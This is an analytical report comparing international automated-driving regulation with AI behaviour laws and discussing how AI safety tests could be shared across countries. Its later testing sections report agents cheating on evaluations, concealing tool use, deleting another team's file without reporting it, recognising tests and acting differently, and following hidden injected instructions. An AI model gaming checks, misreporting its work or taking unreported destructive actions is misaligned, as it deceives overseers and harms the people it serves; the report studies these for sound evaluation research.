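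A country can still ban a dangerous vehicle on its own territory, as with any other approval under the 1958 Agreement. The duty to accept an approval concerns the sale of the vehicle, and rules on its use remain largely national. A government could presumably still require a licence for a robotaxi service or keep automated lorries out of a city centre. OICA, the carmakers' association, told WP.29 in March 2026 that rules on the use of the technology needed further harmonisation.

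Governments have not yet settled how far to recognise each other's audits of safety management systems, and the question is on the work list for the second phase, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In September 2026, industry associations objected to a proposal that the same authority should certify a company's management systems and approve its vehicles. Under this proposal, a manufacturer that uses different authorities for different models might need two or three approvals of the same management system. The authorities have reason to want the rule, because an authority that has never examined a company has less basis for trusting its safety case.

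### Reservations and unfinished work

The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but sees them as the start of a framework that must change as evidence accumulates. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) argues that the real test will be experience on the road. It also warns that ordinary owners may not know how to use the system safely even if the car is technically able to drive itself, and argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

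Some of the problems are in the text of the UN Regulation itself. A British paper of September 2026 found requirements with no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that matched no requirement. A manufacturer could therefore pass every prescribed assessment with one of its obligations unchecked. The official guidance should resolve some of the ambiguities, but WP.29 cannot adopt it before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If the Regulation enters into force in January, the first applicants and authorities will have to work from draft guidance.

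In many automated cars, separate components detect objects, predict their movements and plan a route, so a safety case can deal with each component in turn. Newer "end-to-end" systems use a single AI model for all of this. Japan told the working group in October 2026 that such systems could respond more flexibly to traffic, but that their decisions were harder to inspect and reproduce, and that investigators might struggle to find the cause of an accident. It proposed identifying the issues first and amending the rules later. The Netherlands suggested an audited AI management system for manufacturers, which would avoid the need for specific AI tests and for new approvals when models are updated. This would move the rules further towards regulating the company rather than the product. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

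### How much depends on the task

The vote in June shows that governments can agree on how an AI-controlled machine should behave, even when some approve products before sale and others rely on self-certification. They agreed without the numerical limit on risk that Levy and Perl consider missing from AI law. It is still unknown whether they will trust each other's judgement of a safety case, because no authority can grant an approval under the UN Regulation until it is in force.

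Driving is well suited to such an agreement. It is one task, and countries already have traffic laws and an idea of what a competent driver does. The operational design domain limits what the manufacturer has to prove. Failures often leave physical evidence, and the manufacturer can collect data from its cars.

A general-purpose language model has few of these advantages. People use the same model to write software, ask about symptoms and draft contracts, so its developer cannot compare it with a single kind of human professional, or define its conditions of use nearly as precisely as those of a driving system limited to motorways in daylight. Harmful advice may leave no trace outside the conversation. Alibaba cannot monitor the copies of Qwen that other people run on their own machines.

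The Singapore housing assistant is much closer to the automated car. The estate agency could limit it to questions about flats and mortgages, compare its answers with those of a careful estate agent, and record its errors. But a convincing safety case would also need information about the model, which only Alibaba and AI Singapore have.

Vehicle regulators have a similar difficulty when one supplier sells a driving system to several carmakers. In October 2026 the United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency considered approving such systems as separate units, which would avoid repeating the same assessment for every type of vehicle. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of their paper, they warned that the requirements are hard to divide between supplier and carmaker, that a supplier might withhold information, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. They suggested that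 both companies share the safety management requirements and that validation still take place in vehicles. An AI regulator that followed this approach could examine a model once, but would still have to test the products that companies build on it.

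## What AI behaviour laws require and where they conflict

Governments negotiated the 2026 driving rules together, but they have written their rules for chatbots and image generators separately. Two of these laws may require the same thing in different words. One may require more than the other, so a product that meets the stricter law meets both. Or they may contradict each other, so any product that complies with one violates the other.

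The table compares the main rules on four behaviours.

| Behaviour | European Union | China | United States | South Korea | How the rules fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing that one is a machine | Yes, unless it is obvious | Yes, for companion services | Yes, for companion chatbots in California and New York | Yes, for generative AI | Agree at the start of a chat, differ in degree on reminders |
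| Refusing sexual images of real people | Systems need safeguards against making them without consent | Ban on all obscene content | Federal law punishes publication and makes platforms remove the images | Criminal law punishes people who make, keep or view them | Differ in degree |
| Answering political questions | AI Act has no rule on the views expressed | Model must refuse some and answer others, within official limits | Models that federal agencies buy must be truthful and neutral | AI Basic Act has no rule on the views expressed | China and US federal purchasing rules contradict each other |
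| Responding to a user in danger | AI Act has no specific duty | Companion services must intervene and alert a contact person | Companion chatbots in California and New York must refer the user to crisis services | AI Basic Act has no specific duty | Differ in degree, with a possible privacy conflict |

### Which products the laws cover

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, contains the Act's main disclosure duties. According to the European Commission's guidelines (2026), the article covers AI systems but not general-purpose models as such. Alibaba therefore has no duty under Article 50 when it publishes Qwen's weights, though the Commission encourages model developers to help. If the estate agency offered its housing assistant to customers in Europe, it would have to comply as a system provider, even though it is based in Singapore. Releasing a finished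 system under an open-source licence does not remove the duty.

China regulates services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file those algorithms with the authorities and carry out a safety assessment, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview of Chinese AI rules (解, 任 and 周, 2026). The 2023 measures on generative AI put similar duties on providers of chatbots and image generators, so a public chatbot normally needs both a filing and an assessment before launch. An app that only calls a model already on file can usually use a simpler registration process.

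Separate Chinese rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover "human-like interaction services", meaning AI that imitates a person's character and offers continuing emotional contact. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists customer service, knowledge questions and work assistants among the exclusions. The law firm thinks the rules are unlikely to apply to providers outside China.

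In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 sets conditions only on the language models that federal agencies buy. Several states regulate companion chatbots. California's law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not bots used only for customer service. The housing assistant would therefore fall outside both the Chinese and the Californian companion rules. Article 50 would still cover it, as would South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has been in force since 22 January 2026 and applies to generative AI in general.

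### Disclosing that a chatbot is a machine

Under Article 50, the provider must design an interactive system so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the start of the interaction. The European Commission considers one prominent notice sufficient in most cases. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or stating only that it "uses LLMs". The system must also disclose that it is AI when a user asks, or when the conversation suggests the user is confused.

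The law makes an exception where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are interacting with AI. The Commission would limit this exception to cases with almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers can qualify, but a help-desk chatbot open to the public cannot, because customers may mistake its replies for a human's. The provider must also consider children and elderly people if they are likely to use the system.

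The guidelines go further for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. An agent must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the housing assistant emailed the owner of a flat to arrange a viewing, the email would have to state that an AI sent it and which customer or company the AI represents. If a provider cannot predict whether its agent will interact with people other than its user, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, notes that this may be more than providers had expected.

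The rule about naming the person behind the agent is also less secure than the rule about disclosing AI. Article 50 requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system, and the guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the article more narrowly. Under the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the guidelines were to apply only after formal adoption in all languages, although the duties themselves began two weeks after that date. By 5 November, the guidelines were available on the Commission's website in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages.

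The other countries' rules have different triggers. California requires a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. China requires companion services to tell users that they are not talking to a real person. South Korea requires companies to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI. A clear notice at the start of every conversation would satisfy all of these rules. Providers would not have to work out which exceptions they could use, and authorities could easily check for the notice.

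The laws differ more on reminders during a conversation. According to Latham & Watkins, Chinese companion services must remind users who show signs of dependence that the content comes from AI, and must display the time spent after every two consecutive hours of use. New York requires companion services to repeat their disclosure at least every three hours. California sets the same interval for users the operator knows are minors, and the reminder must also suggest a break. The European Commission expects periodic reminders from AI companions and from systems that give financial or health advice, but sets no interval. A provider could show everyone a message every two hours that gives the time spent, suggests a break and states that the chatbot is an AI. That would meet the fixed intervals, though a European authority could still ask for more frequent reminders in a risky case.

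Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that providers can rely on a code of practice that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have found adequate. China has required both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata since September 2025. One image can carry both the European and Chinese marks, so a provider can comply with both laws. But a laboratory that has confirmed that European software detects the European mark would still need to test whether Chinese software detects the Chinese one.

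People who use AI professionally have separate duties. In the EU, they must disclose deepfakes (realistic but false images, sound or video) and AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest. The duty for text does not apply if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Testing the model or chatbot cannot show whether a newspaper has complied.

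### Refusing sexual images of real people

This month, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the AI Act's first specific ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include it. The Council and the European Parliament each added a version during the negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission and regulators in the United Kingdom and Ireland were investigating cases of AI-generated sexualised images at the time.

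The ban covers realistic images, video, sound and similar material that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depict the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or changes that do not make an existing picture more revealing, such as a new background. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material regardless of consent, but allows lawful testing of a system's safeguards.

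A provider breaks the law if it puts a system on the market for the purpose of making such material. It can also break the law with a general image generator, if two conditions are met:

- The system's design makes such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification.
- The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that it observes or learns about.

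One isolated result would not be enough to break the law, but a prompt that regularly makes the system undress people in photographs could be. Business users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material.

The European Union describes safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Safeguards could include filters, training the model to refuse, and ways for victims to report images. The EU sets no maximum failure rate, so two authorities could test the same generator, measure the same rate and reach different conclusions. Because the requirement will rise as safeguards improve, a provider could also fall below it without changing its product, whereas a compliant headlamp stays compliant unless the Regulation changes.

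China's rules are broader than the EU ban. China's human-like AI measures prohibit obscene and pornographic content in general, and its standard for generative AI treats the promotion of pornography and the unauthorised use of someone's likeness as safety risks. An adult's consent makes an image lawful under the EU ban, but China's rules against pornography still apply.

American and South Korean law focus more on people's conduct. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. South Korean criminal law punishes people who make sexual deepfakes of others against their will and, since 2024, people who keep or view them. Neither law specifies how often an image generator must refuse to make such images.

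None of these rules requires a system to produce sexual images, so a company could refuse all such requests and satisfy every country on this point. But it would lose lawful uses, such as images made with an adult's consent. It might also refuse too much at first, since a filter that blocks nudity can also block medical illustrations. A company that wants to keep the lawful uses in Europe has to build a second configuration for China.

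### Responding to a user in danger

California prohibits operators from offering a companion chatbot unless they have a protocol for preventing it from producing suicidal content. The protocol must include referring a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis line or similar service. Operators must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how often they made such referrals. New York also requires companion services to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help. The privacy association IAPP notes that US state legislatures have passed laws on disclosure and user safety similar to China's.

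China goes further. If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must produce calming content and encourage the person to seek help. Latham & Watkins reports that if the provider detects a threat to life, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. An earlier draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly mentioned self-harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this logistically complicated and cited the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who argued that a stranger suddenly joining a seemingly private conversation could make matters worse.

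The AI Act has no specific instructions for such a conversation. Its bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people could apply to a chatbot that encouraged self-harm, and the guidelines mention emotional distress as a reason for repeated disclosure. South Korea's AI Basic Act has no equivalent of the Californian protocol either.

A chatbot could give the user a crisis number and also alert an emergency contact, which would cover the main duties in both California and China. But alerting a contact, the stricter Chinese requirement, may be unlawful elsewhere. In Europe, a company would have to collect a contact's details from the user and then tell that person something highly sensitive about the user's health. European data protection law allows some disclosures to save a life, but it does not give companies general permission to alert a contact whenever software detects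 distress.

A provider could avoid the problem by using the same method to recognise danger everywhere and changing only the response by country, as it would have to do anyway to give local crisis line numbers. Authorities could then share tests of whether the system recognises a suicidal message in a given language and avoids encouraging suicide, and each could check for the response its own law requires.

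Penalties also vary. People harmed by a violation in California can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. China's companion rules allow fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm, according to Latham & Watkins. This is a small sum for a large technology company, but the authorities can also order it to stop the service.

### China's numerical test

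Chinese authorities have something that most AI regulators lack, a published standard with test sizes and pass marks. GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025, and its introduction states that it supports the filing, registration and testing of generative AI services. It is formally a recommended standard. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), an English translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, includes an editor's note that doubts how enforceable its more stringent measures are. The test itself is nonetheless specific:

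| Set of questions | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Questions that test for risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of replies free of all listed risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The standard lists 31 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, gender discrimination, breach of privacy and unreliable advice. The test questions must cover every language and content type the service supports, and the question sets need updating at least once a month. With the smallest permitted samples, a model could pass even if it gave up to 100 risky replies out of 1,000 and answered 15 of the 300 questions it should have refused.

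The limit on refusals prevents a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything. The questions it must answer cover China's political system, history, culture, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A specialised model may leave out topics irrelevant to its field, but those topics must then be included in the questions it must refuse. A Chinese version of the housing assistant might therefore have to refuse a question about the Ming dynasty that a general chatbot in the same country would have to answer.

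The 90% requirement applies to "model-generated content", which CSET's translation defines as the model's direct output before any other processing, so a filter that deletes bad replies would not improve the score. European law on intimate images, by contrast, counts output filters among the possible safeguards. An image generator could therefore score too low in China but be acceptable in Europe as a complete system.

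### A political question with no common answer

The American executive order sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. A model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty. It must also be politically neutral, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology to avoid. Agencies write these principles into contracts, and a supplier that breaks them can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

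Suppose a company wants to offer one model, with identical settings, to the Chinese public and to an American federal agency. A user asks for the main arguments for and against Taiwan's formal independence. China's standard lists inciting separatism and undermining national unity among the risks it covers. It does not give this question as an example, but a reply that made a serious case for independence would very probably count as risky content.

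The company has several options, none of which works in both places:

- **Give both sides.** This suits the American agency, but the Chinese assessor would probably mark it as a failure.
- **Give only Beijing's position.** This avoids the Chinese objection. In the United States it builds in a political judgement that the user did not request. The company might disclose the policy in its documentation, but an analysis that leaves out one side's arguments would still be hard to reconcile with the duty to be truthful.
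- **Refuse this question.** A Chinese assessor could accept this. But if the model answers the same question about Scotland or Quebec, its silence about Taiwan is itself a political choice.
- **Refuse all political questions.** This is more even-handed, but the model would then refuse many of the questions about China's political system and history that it must answer under the Chinese standard. It would also be of little use to a government agency.

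The 5% tolerance in the Chinese test leaves a small gap. Only 20 of the questions a model should refuse have to be about separatism. In a set of 500, a model could answer all 20, refuse the rest and still pass with a refusal rate of 96%. But the standard also requires at least 20 questions each on subversion and on harm to national security or the national image, and a model that answered all 60 would fail with a rate of 88%. Passing the test would not make the replies legal, because the content prohibitions in Chinese law have no 5% allowance.

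This conflict affects only companies that want to serve both customers. A private American firm can buy a model that refuses to discuss Taiwan, and the AI Act does not prohibit such a model either. The two governments also do not disagree about every political question. For example, a model could describe how a bill passes through the US Congress in the same words in both countries.

A company that wants both customers could use different settings for each, such as by adding Chinese instructions to the system prompt or fine-tuning a separate version of the model. Filtering the replies would be simplest, but it would not improve the Chinese content score. If the company fine-tunes the model, the Chinese and American tests apply to two different sets of weights, and neither government learns much from the other's result.

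Vehicle regulators already use the same test for countries that need different products. Regulation 149, for example, covers headlamps for both left-hand and right-hand traffic. AI authorities could in theory similarly test how reliably a model follows whatever political instructions a country sets. If China and the United States shared such a test, each government would be helping to certify that models obey the other's rules, even though it considers those rules propaganda or subversion.

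## Testing AI behaviour so that another country can accept the result

Suppose a country requires chatbots to refuse at least 95% of requests for help with fraud. A laboratory there tests a chatbot and reports that it passed. To rely on the report, an authority abroad needs to know what the laboratory asked, what it counted as a refusal and how it set up the chatbot. The authority also needs to know how much the score could change if another laboratory repeated the test.

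### What the laboratory has to specify

Laboratories need a shared definition of "refuse" because they could reasonably grade the same reply differently. For example, a chatbot might warn that fraud is illegal and then explain half of a fraudulent scheme.

The laboratory must also keep the instructions it gives the model constant, because a small change can alter the model's behaviour. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's Astra model to play chess in a test of "your ability". In all 20 games the model used a chess engine available on the machine, and it never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang defined "your ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five games. Whether the first 20 games count as cheating depends on what "your ability" includes.

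A cheating rate means little without details of how it was measured. Three audits of AI agents on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, found rates of 0.3%, 3.4% and 37.1% (Kouremetis, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*). The lowest is a share of all recorded runs, while the other two are shares of successful runs, and the three audits covered different sets of runs. Nobody could tell from the percentages alone whether the models or the methods caused the difference. The highest figure comes from Kouremetis's study of 22 models, which also tested instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions lowered the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more.

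The questions should cover the same range of requests as the rule. If all 500 concern fake invoices, the result gives little information about romance scams.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, covers many of the other details in its guide for independent testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Testers should record the exact model version, the company that runs it, whether its safeguards were on, the temperature, and the reasoning effort, which is how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most likely word, replies can vary because of how the provider processes requests in batches. Some providers run compressed versions of a model, which may behave differently from the original. For a finished product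 such as the Singapore housing assistant, the list would also have to include the system prompt, the tools and any filters.

The guide also advises testers to keep full logs of the questions, the replies and the grading, so that others can check more than the final score. To repeat the test, they need access to the same version of the model. A laboratory can store its own copy of Qwen's weights, but a company that offers its model only through its own servers can withdraw a version at any time.

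### Why a second laboratory could fail the same chatbot

Suppose the first laboratory asks 500 questions and the chatbot refuses 480, or 96%. The standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 500), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, is roughly 94% to 98%. The true refusal rate, which the laboratory would find if it could ask every question of this kind, could therefore be below the legal minimum even though the chatbot passed.

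A second laboratory could test the same chatbot just as carefully and fail it. If the chatbot's true refusal rate is exactly 96%, a laboratory that draws a new set of 500 questions will count fewer than the 475 refusals needed to pass about 11% of the time.

The opposite error matters more to a country that accepts foreign results. A chatbot with a true rate of 94% should fail, but it will pass about 20% of the time. If its developer could try three laboratories and submit only the best report, the chatbot would have almost an even chance of approval. The 1958 Agreement prevents this by allowing only one application for each vehicle type. An AI regulator could do something similar by requiring developers to register every test before it starts.

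The law could also require the lower end of the interval, instead of the score itself, to reach 95%. With 500 questions, the chatbot would need at least 483 refusals. With 2,000 questions, a score of 96% would be enough, because the interval would narrow to about 95.1% to 96.9%. The choice depends partly on cost, since a small developer may struggle to pay for the larger test in every language.

If the accepting country runs its own test, it should compare the two results before blaming the first laboratory. A second count of 470 refusals is below the limit, but a difference of ten between two samples of 500 could easily arise by chance.

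These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Fifty fraud schemes, each worded in ten ways, provide less information than 500 different schemes. The interval also leaves out the effects of language, settings and wording. The trivial wording changes that Stanovsky and colleagues tried shifted most models' results by more than the sampling error in this example.

### What governments learned from testing together

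The network behind the guide began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the network took its current name in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator.

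Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have carried out three joint testing exercises. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, the network tested a model on two software platforms and compared how differences in method affected the results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third, which tested agents. The network published the third exercise's results in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

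| | Second exercise | Third exercise, fraud and data leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, as chatbots | Two unnamed models, as agents with simulated tools |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Size | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |
| Grading | One model, with human checks | Two models, with human checks |
| Main result | Safety in other languages within about 10–15% of English | Pass rates of 33–57% for one model and 14–35% for the other |

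For the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into languages including French, Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts dealt with privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the tests, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with slightly different computing setups. The models performed worst on jailbreaking and best on intellectual property.

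A 10% gap between languages would matter a great deal under a 95% rule, so an authority in Kenya could not rely on an English test of a chatbot that people there will use in Kiswahili.

Translation alone does not solve this. Vij and colleagues found that the models avoided direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, and attributed this to politeness. A grader looking for an outright "no" could mark such replies as failures. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, some replies began with a warning but went on to give partial harmful instructions, so a grader that read only the first sentence would wrongly pass them. Some translated prompts still contained English names or references to Japanese media figures. The report recommends adapting prompts to each culture, which makes them more realistic but means that countries no longer ask exactly the same questions.

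In the third exercise, some tasks were requests to do something harmful. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. A third group were ordinary tasks with a risk the agent had to notice, such as a password in a batch of messages due to be published.

The low pass rates in this exercise measure more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use its tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in technical failures. The testers caused some technical failures themselves. One simulated tool for searching GitHub, a site for sharing software, did not recognise the site's normal search commands. Translators also sometimes changed a name in a task but left the original in the tool the agent needed.

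Human graders also disagreed about some of the tasks. For example, they were unsure whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the person's name. The answer may depend on national privacy law, so a laboratory that graded this task would be deciding a legal question that countries could answer differently.

In a separate set of tests, the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two models hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. Raising the temperature made one model less successful but had no clear effect on the other, possibly because the second model's other settings already limited its choice of unlikely words. Fixing the temperature alone may therefore not make two tests comparable.

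The testers gave the models ten attempts at each puzzle. On one set of 79, one model solved 39 puzzles in only some of its attempts, and the other model 45. Uncertainty about the average fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

A behaviour standard would have to specify how to count mixed results. Suppose a chatbot has a 4% chance of giving harmful help each time it answers a test question, and a laboratory asks each question ten times. The chatbot scores about 96% if the laboratory averages all the replies, but about 66% if a single harmful reply fails the question.

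Members ran these exercises to improve their methods, not to approve models. The main results in the second exercise, and in the fraud and data-leak tests of the third, came from a single run. The network's guide accompanied a meeting in Seoul, which UK AISI describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The guide deals mainly with capabilities and expressly excludes tests of refusals and of propensities (what a model tends to do), so it still leaves out much of what behaviour standards need.

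### When another model does the grading

A person can read 500 replies in a few days, but not the many thousands that a test in ten languages produces, so laboratories often use a language model as the grader. Asking more questions reduces sampling error but not the grader's errors. Suppose a chatbot refused 470 of 500 requests and helped with the other 30. If the grader's only errors are to mistake ten of the harmful replies for refusals, it is wrong about only 2% of the replies, but the laboratory will report 480 refusals and the chatbot will pass.

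The grading models in the third exercise were much less accurate than that. Seah and colleagues report that one model disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually more lenient than people, although they were stricter in Mandarin. They classified one task as harmless even though it asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts. In another case, a grading model's output described an agent starting a harmful task but still labelled the result an outright refusal.

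These tasks were unusually hard to grade because the model had to judge a whole series of actions. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a model was highly effective at recognising clear cases of cheating in programming tests. A model may therefore be a good grader only for rules with few borderline cases.

The network's guide advises testers to have people grade a representative sample and compare their grades with the grading model's. The laboratory can then estimate how often the grading model errs in each direction and correct the score. In the third exercise, Singapore kept the models' verdicts off the sheet where people recorded their own, to avoid influencing the human graders, although they could still consult the verdicts. People also make mistakes, and some graders in the second exercise changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

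When a model checks test runs for violations, people need to review both the violations it finds and the runs it clears, so that they can estimate how many it missed. The US standards institute NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its software detected, but warns that the software may have missed others.

The standard should also specify the grading model and its instructions. In the third exercise, the grading models had to work out what kind of task the agent had faced, although the testers already knew. France tried a version of the instructions without this step. If the developer updates a grading model, the same replies may receive different scores, so the laboratory should test the new version on old replies before using it.

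Some tests can avoid the problem by using software to detect violations. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds opportunities to cheat into computing tasks so that software can detect whether an agent used them. A program could similarly check whether a chatbot's opening message contains a required disclosure. This works only when the test designer can specify the violation in advance.

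### One test for many developers

Government exercises have compared only a few models at a time. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to apply the same tests to models from many developers. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates for 20 models, ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

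Because all the models faced the same scenarios, a difference this large is very unlikely to come from the test method. Small differences are less informative. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. If a law set a limit of 5%, this test could not show with much confidence whether the model complied.

Results from another evaluator would not fit into the same ranking. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. AISI counts any shortcut that breaks the rules or goes beyond the task's scope as cheating. In hacking tests with 475 runs for each model, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 12.6% of the time and Claude 4.7 Opus 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI used different tasks and models from Gray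 Swan, so its 9.1% does not mean that Claude 4.7 Opus would cheat less than a model with 10% in Gray Swan's test.

The tracker also lacks much of what an approval authority would need. Gray Swan ranks the models, but a government would have to decide how much cheating is acceptable. The reports cover released models rather than the products that other companies build on them, so they would not show how the Singapore housing assistant behaves with its own instructions and tools. A good score on one hazard also does not predict a good score on another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions, yet its Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs.

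Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. An authority that relied on its results would probably also want regular independent audits, as the EU now requires for vehicle-testing laboratories.

### Models that recognise a test

A laboratory can follow all of these steps and still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently during tests. Engineers programmed Volkswagen's diesel cars to do this, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

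*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models saw 746 records of conversations and computing tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered questions such as whether the person seemed to have a real problem to solve. For a random test and a random real record, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

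These figures are probably an upper estimate, because the researchers asked the models directly. They also depend on the real conversations used for comparison. All the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more like real use, and mixing conversations from different developers could change the ranking. Two authorities would need to use the same set of real conversations to agree on how recognisable a test is.

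Most models rarely say unprompted that they suspect a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports one set of experiments in which the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models differed measurably between test prompts and prompts from real use.

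The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to mention that it was in a test. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it, so its normal test results may have been too favourable. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Knecht and colleagues, who edited the written reasoning of open-weight models to add or remove statements about being tested. This had little or no effect on the models' answers.

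Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Some agents in the third joint exercise carried out harmful tasks while treating them as a simulation. One created a fake identity, used it to submit an official application, and then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It might have refused if it had believed the application was real. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English-language cases in which agents seemed aware of the simulation, and blamed much of this on unrealistic tools.

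Evaluators have several ways to respond:

- **Report it.** Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of how recognisable each test is along with the results. The network's guide asks evaluators to report when models mention being tested, but warns that a model's silence does not show that it is unaware.
- **Use real conversations.** OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. This makes the prompt more realistic, but traces of the original model's style remain even when researchers replace several messages.
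- **Change the model's internal activity.** Researchers trained a model to add certain notes to its computer code only during tests. They could reduce this habit by shifting the model's internal activity towards the pattern of real use. A laboratory can do this with Qwen, but for a closed model it needs the developer's help.
- **Withhold a verdict.** One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

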